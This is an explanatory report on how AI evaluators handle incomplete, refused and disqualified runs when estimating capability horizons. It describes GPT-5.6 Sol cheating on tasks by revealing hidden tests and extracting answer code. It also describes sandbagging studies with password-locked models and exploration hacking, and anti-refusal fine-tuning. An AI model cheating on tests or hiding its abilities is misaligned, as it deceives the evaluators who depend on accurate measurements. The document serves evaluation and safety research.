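The bootstrap samples whole families because runs on the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs. They found that an AI's attempts at a given task all passed or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Further attempts at the same task therefore add little information, and an evaluator who loses every run on one long task can't make up for it with extra runs on other tasks.

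### Failures on the longest tasks

The longest tasks strongly influence a capable model's 50% horizon because only they are near the length at which its success rate falls to one half. The invented results below are for a suite with equal numbers of tasks at four lengths. The last two columns show the results of fitting METR's model to each row.

| Treatment of the 16-hour tasks | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
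|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large token budget | 92% | 82% | 62% | 38% | 8 h | about 70 min |
| Cap that removes half the successes | 92% | 82% | 62% | 19% | 4.8 h | about 70 min |
| Tasks dropped from the suite | 92% | 82% | 62% | – | 8 h | about 70 min |

A tight cap on the 16-hour tasks lowers the 50% horizon by 40%, even though results on the other tasks are unchanged. The extra failures make the whole curve steeper. The 80% horizon barely changes because it depends mainly on the shorter tasks.

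Dropping the 16-hour tasks leaves the estimate at 8 hours but removes the evidence on how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The longest remaining tasks take only 4 hours, so the estimate now lies outside the data. If the model had done 10 points better or worse on the 4-hour tasks, the horizon would be 23 hours or 4.6 hours. With the 16-hour tasks still in the suite, the same change would give 10 hours or 6.5 hours.

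METR has few long tasks, so losing some of them could affect its estimates. In its January update, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take humans 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Because none takes longer than 30 hours, it considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

Failures on very short tasks can lengthen the estimated 50% horizon. METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Scoring crashed runs on five-minute tasks as failures could therefore make a strong model look more capable.

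Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. If a model's success rate crosses 50% in that range, changing the results of a few runs can therefore raise or lower its estimated horizon by a large factor. They estimate that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

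### GPT-5.6 Sol's disqualified runs

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

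| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None would have passed honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | On comparable tasks, they would have passed honestly as often as the other runs did |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – | All would have passed honestly |

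Each of these runs finished with a result, but METR disqualified the run because of how the model had obtained that result. The runs don't show whether the model could have passed by permitted means, and in that respect they resemble refusals more than runs that reached their cap. The case is still relevant because changing only the inclusion rule, with the same runs and statistical model, changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24.

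Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. As the invented example shows, results from fewer long tasks place little constraint on the slope of the curve, and some bootstrap samples will contain hardly any long tasks that the model failed. The curves fitted to those samples fall so slowly that they reach 50% only at very long task lengths. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work and about 380 times the length of the longest task in the suite. The estimate also rose, because the runs that METR removed had counted as failures.

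Each of the first two estimates lies outside the other's interval. Someone who saw only the first would conclude with apparent confidence that the horizon was no more than 40 hours, roughly a working week. If a policy threshold were set at 40 hours, the model would be below it under METR's standard rule and above it under either of the others.

METR says none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

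A second set of runs might have narrowed the range. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators could repeat the disqualified runs with clearer rules or after fixing the weaknesses the model exploited.

METR's public chart does not include GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest entry in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026, and in October Nguyen and Fithian still describe that entry as the end of the series. METR only includes estimates it is confident in. This policy is reasonable, but the trend may be missing the models whose results depend most on how disputed runs are treated.

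### AISI's cyber horizons at two budgets

AISI's estimates, which use the capture-the-flag suite and an 80% success rate, show the effect of runs that were actually cut short. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at that cap. AISI chose a low cap to keep success rates in a measurable range and make models comparable over time.

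AISI later compared this cap with one of 50 million tokens. With the larger cap, the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI also found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger cap.

AISI says it fitted these horizons to "token-censored success rates" but does not define the phrase. In survival statistics, a censored run has an unknown outcome. Here the phrase almost certainly means that a run counts as unsolved at 2.5 million tokens if the model has not found the flag by then, even if it finds the flag later. McFadyen and colleagues score AISI's cyber runs this way and call such scores "budget-censored lower bounds", which fits this reading.

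The size of the gap between the horizons at the two token budgets also supports the reading that AISI counted unsolved runs as failures. If AISI had excluded them as unknown, most of the remaining runs would have been successes at either budget, and the horizon at 2.5 million tokens could hardly have been so much shorter. The 2-hour figure therefore describes what models can do within 2.5 million tokens.

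The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extends past the data. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. In its earlier post, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. Its later fit includes a penalty on the curve's parameters, which can produce a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task. In that case, the penalty may affect the estimate as much as the runs do.

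An 80% horizon of about 2 hours seems low given AISI's earlier report that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Failures on shorter tasks or the penalty could explain the low figure, or AISI may have taken the frontier value from the fitted trend instead of from the best model. The sevenfold gap is best treated as a rough indication of the cap's effect.

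With such a gap, models tested at 2.5 million tokens would need about 13 months to reach the 14-hour horizon that current models already have at 50 million. Going from 2 to 14 hours takes $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8, doublings, at 4.7 months each. An evaluator who used the smaller budget would therefore see models cross a 14-hour threshold more than a year late.

The delay estimate assumes that the trend continues at the same rate and that both horizons are accurate. Leaving out any single model changes AISI's doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives a delay of 12 to 14 months. With AISI's November 2025 estimate of an 8-month doubling time, the delay would be 22 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the 4.7-month trend, so the true delay could also be shorter.

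The 50-million-token horizon has been growing faster, so the calculation does not mean that 13 months ago it stood at 2 hours. If its doubling time is 4.7 months divided by 1.6, or about 2.9 months, it passed 2 hours only about 8 months ago.

METR has not published a comparison like AISI's. It says it checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens, but it does not report the results of those checks or give horizons at several budgets. Any run that needed more tokens than it had would lower the estimated horizon, and such runs are likely to be on the longest tasks.

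### Incomplete human attempts

The human completion times on the horizontal axis of METR's curve are also censored. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, leaving out failed attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), by the writer of one of the tasks, reports that testers could abandon tasks if they were making no progress, and that most attempts had an effective limit of eight hours.

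Excluding these attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. abstractapplic imagines two tasks, one that takes 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. If only attempts of under 8 hours count, the successful times for both tasks have the same distribution, and METR would record a geometric mean of about 4 hours for each. The true geometric means are about 4.7 and 38 hours.

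In practice, METR would often notice the difference. Only 7% of attempts at the longer task would finish within 8 hours, so four testers would all fail about three quarters of the time. METR would then use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no usable human time because METR could not obtain one or considered it invalid, for instance because too few people had succeeded. The bias is therefore likely to be smaller for typical tasks than in this example.

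Survival analysis would use the unfinished attempts. In a hypothetical example, two testers finish a task in 3 and 5 hours, a third quits after 4, and a fourth is still working when time runs out at 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median is 5 hours, because it also counts the two unfinished attempts as needing more than 4 and 8 hours.

METR acknowledges that this method would increase its task lengths. It left out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This is a fair objection, since an attempt abandoned because of a broken tool is little evidence of how long the task takes. However, testers also quit because they are tired or stuck, and those testers are more likely to be slow. This is another case of informative stopping, so survival analysis that doesn't adjust for it would probably still give times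 that are too short.

METR uses two pooling rules in one estimate. It excludes people who don't finish and counts AIs that don't finish as failures. Both choices tend to shorten the horizon. If every task took people 25% longer than recorded, every model's horizon would also be 25% longer.

### Noise in the longest tasks

Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect on the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved one that really takes 10 hours.

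To measure how noise in the task lengths affects horizons, METR added more random noise, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats this figure with caution, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. It concludes that the correction for frontier models could be about 30%, but might be anything from 0% to 60%. Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

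The two errors partly offset each other, though they mostly affect different tasks. Omitting failed human attempts shortens the measured length of tasks for which METR has some successful human times, and few of those times can exceed eight hours. Most longer tasks have no human times, so their lengths are estimates. Horizons of a few hours may therefore be somewhat too short, and those above eight hours are more likely to be too long. Nobody has tested this directly. METR says its analysis does not yet model failed human attempts, so the size of that effect is unknown.

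The estimates could be biased as well as noisy. No tester completed abstractapplic's task, and METR's estimate relied largely on hours reported by a playtester abstractapplic had recruited. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher. abstractapplic says they reported honestly, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis in 2025 without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the overall trend barely changed. This is less reassuring now, because models at the time had horizons of under an hour and failed most of the long tasks, so it hardly mattered whether a task's length was 10 hours or 20. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, those long tasks determine the horizon estimate.

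### Pooling rules and other modelling choices

METR's sensitivity analysis from March 2026 makes it possible to compare these effects with more ordinary statistical choices.

| Change | Estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a penalty that METR had applied to the slope by mistake | 50% horizons of recent models | Down by up to 20% |
| Using another reasonable curve | 50% horizons of recent models | Down by up to 35% |
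| Excluding publicly available tasks | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Down by 40% |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | 50% horizons of frontier models | Down by about 30% |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | 50% horizons generally | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Discarding cheating runs instead of failing them | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Up by a factor of 6 |
| Counting cheating runs as successes | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Up by a factor of at least 24 |
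| Raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens | 80% cyber horizon at the frontier | Up by a factor of about 7 |

The last three changes are much larger than the rest, but they are not typical. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unusually high rate of cheating, and AISI deliberately set its smaller cap low. The result of an evaluation with few disputed runs and a large budget would depend more on the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in its own results.

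Most of METR's statistical alternatives reduce the 50% horizons of recent models, whereas larger budgets and more permissive treatment of failed runs increase them. Some standard choices overstate the horizon and others understate it, so an evaluator can't get a cautious estimate by making the standard choice at every step. The estimates from METR's alternatives generally fall within its published confidence intervals, but the GPT-5.6 Sol figures do not.

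Fitting a single slope to all AIs, instead of METR's usual separate slope for each, would help when long tasks are missing. When METR tried this, predictions for unseen task families improved, and Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell to a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicts better. They also tried more flexible curves, which changed the results for mid-strength models but made little difference for the strongest ones.

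In the invented example without the 16-hour tasks, a 10-point change on the 4-hour tasks moved the horizon between 4.6 and 23 hours. If the evaluator took the slope from other models and it matched the slope in the full data, the range would be about 6 to 11 hours. The evaluator would have to assume that the new model's success falls with task length at the same rate as its predecessors'. A shared slope would probably have narrowed the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol after METR discarded the cheating runs, but METR would still have had to decide whether to discard them.

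## Refusals and hidden abilities

When a model refuses a task, the run does not show whether it could have completed the task. The same is true of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs that METR disqualified for cheating. A run that stops early may not even show whether the model would have refused.

### Refusals that come late

Suppose a model makes 100 runs at a network attack that, like The Last Ones, starts with routine-looking steps. It refuses at once in 10 runs and gets permanently stuck before the first destructive step in another 30. The other 60 runs reach that step after about 8 million tokens, and the model refuses there in 45 of them. Of the 15 runs that continue, 12 complete the attack at about 12 million tokens and 3 fail.

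| Budget per run | Refused | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M tokens | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 10M tokens | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| 15M tokens | 55 | 12 | 33 |

The refusal rate rises from 10% to 55% only because the runs get longer. The model refuses in 75% of the runs that reach the destructive step, but an evaluator who stops at 5 million tokens and counts the 90 unfinished runs as "no refusal" will conclude that it goes along with the attack nine times out of ten. If the model never refused, and the refused runs were otherwise like the rest, about 53 of the 100 runs would succeed. That is four fifths of the 60 that reach the destructive step, plus about five of the 10 that the model refused at once. An evaluator who counts the 90 unfinished runs as failures will instead conclude that the model can't carry out the attack at all.

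In tests, agents sometimes refuse a harmful task after completing part of it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) studied AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools. Some agents ran a harmful search and then declined to post the results. The scoring labels such runs as refusals but still gives credit for the completed steps. Only a small percentage of the refusals came late. However, the study used the easiest version of each task, in which step-by-step instructions reveal the whole plan at the start, so late refusals may be more common when the harm emerges gradually.

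A longer context can also change how often a model refuses. When Hadeliya and colleagues inserted 200,000 tokens of random text after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to either about 10% (according to the paper's abstract) or about 40% (according to its main text). Random text is a poor substitute for an agent's own work history, and it halved GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals.

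Single-prompt tests don't solve the problem. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on AgentHarm, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's multi-turn runs that ended in a refusal was substantially higher than its single-turn refusal rate.

Some refusals are not final. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tracks agents that refuse a dangerous request and then face continued pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of adversarial runs and later gave way in 8% of those. GPT-4o initially refused in 57% and gave way in more than a quarter of those, while Mistral Large 3 gave way after 60% of its refusals. Treating a refusal as a competing event that ends the run is therefore a much better approximation for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Mistral Large 3.

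Continuing a run after a refusal may also influence what the model does next. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks after adding examples of refusals to their history. With 20 refusals in its history, Llama-3.3-70B declined 12.8% of the tasks, compared with 0.6% with none. Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate stayed below 1%. To find out what a model can do after the step it refused, it is therefore safer to start a new conversation at that point than to argue with the model in the old one.

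### Deployed behaviour and underlying ability

The model in the example completes the attack in 12% of runs as deployed, and would complete it in about 53% if it never refused. If the policy threshold is a 50% success rate, the model is well below it as deployed but would be above it without refusals.

Testing a model against a capability threshold requires an estimate of what it can do when it doesn't refuse. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it "has the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model that refuses to help may still have that ability, and an attacker who gets past the refusals can use it.

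To judge how much of the ability the safeguards block, evaluators need the figure for the deployed model as well. In the example, refusals prevent a little over three quarters of the successes. That estimate applies to users who accept a refusal, so evaluators also have to test what happens when users persist.

Developers can measure the underlying ability with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations when both were tested without safeguards, but that the two performed comparably with safeguards in place. Tests of the deployed models alone would not have shown the increase.

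Anthropic tested both the deployed and helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 5 to assess whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The deployed version refused, and the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run one autonomously. The second result is more informative for a capability threshold, because a model could refuse regardless of its skill. But unless the system card states otherwise, its results come from the final model with safeguards, so readers have to check whether each score reflects the model's underlying capability or its behavior with safeguards.

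Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also distinguishes the model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outside evaluators can make the same distinction if the developer gives them access. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

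### How system cards count refusals

OpenAI uses a counting rule. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, it detects refusals with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It then counts the refusals as successes to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". With $s$ successes and $r$ refusals in $n$ attempts, the score is

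$$\frac{s+r}{n}.$$

This rule makes a cautious model look more capable. If two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but one refuses 5 and the other refuses 25, they score 45% and 65%. The post names this adjustment as the suspected cause of the few large increases in GPT-6 Astra's scores.

For a single question that the model either answers or refuses, the rule gives an upper bound under the conditions tested, provided the probes catch every refusal. It fails for long runs that stop too early. In the network example with a cap of 5 million tokens, there are 10 refusals and no successes, so the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, although the model could complete the attack in about 53% of runs.

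Anthropic checked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was holding back in dangerous-capability evaluations. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts, including some from a helpful-only version of the model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to the system card (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). A sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, and the grader can find only behaviour that leaves a visible trace.

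Cards also report refusal rates as a measure of safeguards. Section 8 of an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card gives a refusal rate of 96.72% for malicious coding requests, up from 83.31% for Opus 4.6. These rates don't measure whether the models could have written the malicious code.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so its refusals offer little lasting protection. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, its researchers therefore fine-tuned a near-final version to make it as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

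The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% without reducing general ability. For biology, they also trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology results show that a refusal can completely hide an ability. The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released model's score would presumably have stayed at zero even with more tokens.

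Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either domain, even after fine-tuning.

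The study may not have reached the "worst case" in its title. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also found that the fine-tuned cyber agent often gave up too soon or wasted time on long-running commands. Since the agents on ExploitBench achieved much more when software made them continue, the cyber results may understate what a persistent attacker could get from the model.

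Another difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach new skills as well as remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains to both effects. They also tested a version with only the anti-refusal training, which helps separate the two.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Nobody knows the true limit of gpt-oss, so its results can't show how much ability the fine-tuning missed. Researchers can measure such a gap by hiding a known ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

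Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained small models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The training data had the form

$$D=\{(x,\,y_{\text{weak}})\}\cup\{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\;y_{\text{strong}})\},$$

where $x$ is a problem and $y$ is an answer from the weak or the strong model. The locked model's score with the password shows its full ability. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

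On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When good demonstrations weren't available, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability if the model's initial answers were good enough.

When the model had to explain what was wrong with a faulty program, its score levelled off after a few demonstrations, well below its score with the password. This plateau was misleading and reflected the choice of demonstrations, because the score came very close to the password score when Greenblatt and colleagues instead used demonstrations from the strong model. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left some ability hidden, no matter how many the researchers used.

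Later experiments tested methods against models designed to resist them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means concealing one's true capabilities), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password, and the blue team had to identify those two.

One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, underperformed on most tasks by imitating a smaller model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the Intercode hacking tasks. Its "password" was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools.

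| Method | Effect on Cedar | Effect on Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Less improvement than some honest models | 8 points on Intercode |
| Training against refusals | No improvement | No improvement |
| One demonstration from a different task | 17 points on Intercode, after a science question | Almost no improvement |
| One demonstration from the same task | Scores above those with the password | 35 points on Intercode |

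Without access to training, the blue team spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It even named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. Once it could train the models, it classified two correctly. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking demonstration, so the 35-point gain comes from a test run after the contest.

Anti-refusal training reduced refusals to nearly zero, but performance on the other evaluations generally declined. A helpful-only model that never refuses can therefore still be hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues note that anti-refusal training had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), and that those studies often used training data much closer to the evaluation tasks. They also cite *The Elicitation Game* as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples is effective,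 which agrees with their own results.

Oak's 35-point gain is much larger than the 13 points that the password unlocked, so fine-tuning must have done more than undo the sandbagging. A model in the contest that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on difficult science questions after one demonstration. Such gains make it hard to tell whether a model was sandbagging, but an evaluator estimating a capability threshold can use the higher score either way.

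Sandbagging can also look like ordinary failure. Oak often failed its hacking tasks by making faulty tool calls, and the blue team couldn't rule out that an honest model would do the same. If the success rate of a model that sandbags this way stops rising with more tokens, an evaluator could easily mistake the plateau for the limit of the model's ability.

These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. Both sandbagging models in their study came from the same base model, and all the tasks had clear right answers.

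### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when elicitation can give a developer the upper bound it needs to show that a model is below a threshold. For misuse by people, the best result from the developer's testers bounds what attackers could achieve, provided the testers have more skill and resources than any likely attacker. This bound becomes outdated as scaffolds and training methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the tests.

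The argument is harder to make if the model may underperform on purpose. Prompting a helpful-only model is enough if its training has removed every tendency to hold back. Redwood Research thinks this is plausible for a general aversion to harm, because a model with that aversion would probably have shown it during helpful-only training too. Sandbagging on only a few strategically important tasks could survive such training, as Oak's results illustrate.

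Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself offers a stronger bound, under three conditions:

- **The model must also underperform on the training tasks.** Suppose a developer randomly divides ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training will not affect its sandbagging.
- **The training must penalise underperformance.** It can't do so if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do, as with those from Llama 7B. Human graders may also fail to recognise the best strategies, especially if the model is more skilled than they are.
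- **The training must remove the behaviour it penalises.** A model might perform well only when it recognises that it is in training. Under reinforcement learning, it might avoid promising strategies altogether, so the training never gets a success to reward. This is called exploration hacking.

Redwood Research proposes a partial solution to exploration hacking, in which human overseers suggest a strategy, check whether the model follows it, and write a demonstration if it doesn't. It also argues that fine-tuning should remove sandbagging quickly, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. Single demonstrations succeeded in the password experiments, which supports this claim, at least when the demonstrations come from the same task.

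Researchers still disagree about how likely current models are to sandbag on purpose. When Redwood Research published its post, it believed that models were not capable of targeted sandbagging. METR has since observed that GPT-5.6 Sol is substantially aware of its situation and reasons about the evaluation environment. A model would probably need such awareness to sandbag selectively, but a model that has it doesn't necessarily sandbag. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use found no sandbagging. This is reassuring about obvious cases but may not rule out subtler ones, since the blue team also found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

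Experiments with hidden abilities can't fully settle whether a method can reveal them, because researchers can only check whether it recovers an ability that they already know how to reveal. If a model has an ability that nobody can draw out, researchers have no known score to compare the result with.

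## What evaluators' rules and reports do with incomplete runs

Evaluators have to decide how to treat refusals, crashes and exhausted budgets before anyone can prove that elicitation has found everything a model can do. The most detailed public rules date from 2024, when METR (formerly ARC Evals) published its elicitation guidelines and a protocol for turning scores into decisions. Newer rules mostly address narrower questions, such as how many runs to make or when a run is too dangerous to continue.

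### METR's rules from 2024

Under the guidelines, evaluators improve their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the model on a separate test set. They then read every test run that scored below the maximum and sort the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix works on nearly all tasks | Refusing, giving up with budget left, a crash | Fix the problem and rerun, patch the error and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
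| Real: no obvious fix | Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept | Count as a failure |
| Trade-off: a fix that helps here may do harm elsewhere | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out | Either treat as spurious, or attempt a general fix beforehand and count what remains as failures |

A run that exhausts its budget can belong to any of these types, so the evaluator has to read it to classify it. If someone set the token limit too low by mistake, the failure is a bug and therefore spurious. An agent that checks its work too carefully has made a trade-off. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will need has a real limitation.

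The three remedies for spurious failures can give very different scores. If the four early stops in the ten-run example were spurious, the success rate would be 70% if evaluators counted those runs as successes, and 50% if they reran them and half succeeded. METR left the choice of remedy to the evaluators. Under its guidelines, though, excluding or repeating runs should not lower the score, and a significant drop counts as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

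This one-sided rule makes sense when the aim is to show that a model is below a threshold, because mistakes tend to make the model look more dangerous. It works badly for comparing models. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs, and an evaluator labels every failure spurious and reruns it once without fixing anything, the model would score 51% because it had two chances at each task. To limit evaluators' discretion, METR proposed that a third party read the transcripts and check the reason given for each remaining failure.

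### Margins and repeated looks

METR's protocol also requires an adjustment for elicitation that others might do later, but doesn't fix its size. The adjustment depends on the decision being made. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, for example, has to allow for fine-tuning by outsiders. The protocol's score is a time horizon, $H = 4^L/60$, so adding $\Delta$ levels to $L$ multiplies the horizon by $4^\Delta$. An allowance of half a level doubles it, and the model that scored 1.7 hours in METR's example would count as a 3.4-hour model.

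The only numerical threshold METR offered was a horizon of one hour. It considered a model below that threshold unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. Frontier models now have horizons of many hours on METR's newer measure. The two measures differ somewhat, but these models are clearly above the old threshold, so it can't be used to clear any of them.

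The protocol's minimum budget, twice the cost of human labour, is generous. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, it would allow $2,000 for a single run of a 20-hour task, whereas the most expensive run in AISI's experiment with 50 million tokens cost $60.

METR advises repeating the tasks until the confidence interval lies below the threshold. An evaluator who checks after every round and stops at the first favourable result has several chances to clear a model wrongly. If a model is exactly at the threshold, a single check of a 95% interval wrongly clears it about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for five equally spaced checks. METR's protocol therefore calls for a correction for early stopping.

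METR's current time-horizon reports use a simpler rule, under which every run passes or fails and cheating counts as failure. This can lower a score in a way that would have been suspect under the 2024 guidelines. When the rule made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, METR also published the scores under alternative rules.

### When to stop repeating a task

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an open-source AISI tool that determines during an evaluation whether more runs are worthwhile. Most evaluations repeat every task the same number of times, but optstop stops repeating a task once its result is clear and continues running those that are still uncertain.

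The tool calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. If the interval runs from $\theta_L$ to $\theta_U$, sampling stops when

$$W=\theta_U-\theta_L<\delta.$$

The default probability is 97%. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The tool applies one such limit to repeated attempts at a single task and another to a group of tasks given to the same model.

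Some intervals would take too many runs to become that narrow. For these, optstop has a stabilisation rule, which fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the evaluation when the slope is close to zero. An evaluation that stops under this rule may still have a wide interval, so a report should state which rule applied. If neither rule applies, the evaluation continues to its planned end.

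Stopping tasks at different times leaves some with two attempts and others with ten. To combine them, optstop uses a hierarchical model. For pass-or-fail tasks, this amounts to assuming that the success rates $\theta_i$ vary around a common average:

$$\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

The data determine $\mu$, which sets the centre of the group, and $\sigma$, which measures how much the tasks differ. If both attempts at a task fail, its estimated success rate is still above 0%, because the model pulls the estimate towards the results of the other tasks. Ten attempts provide more evidence, so the pull is weaker. Tasks therefore don't dominate the average just because the evaluator ran them more often.

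### Rare successes

A long series of failures narrows the interval, which is dangerous if a single success would matter. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. If the limit, $\delta$, is 0.05, the actual width must then be below 0.01. The slope rule also becomes five times stricter.

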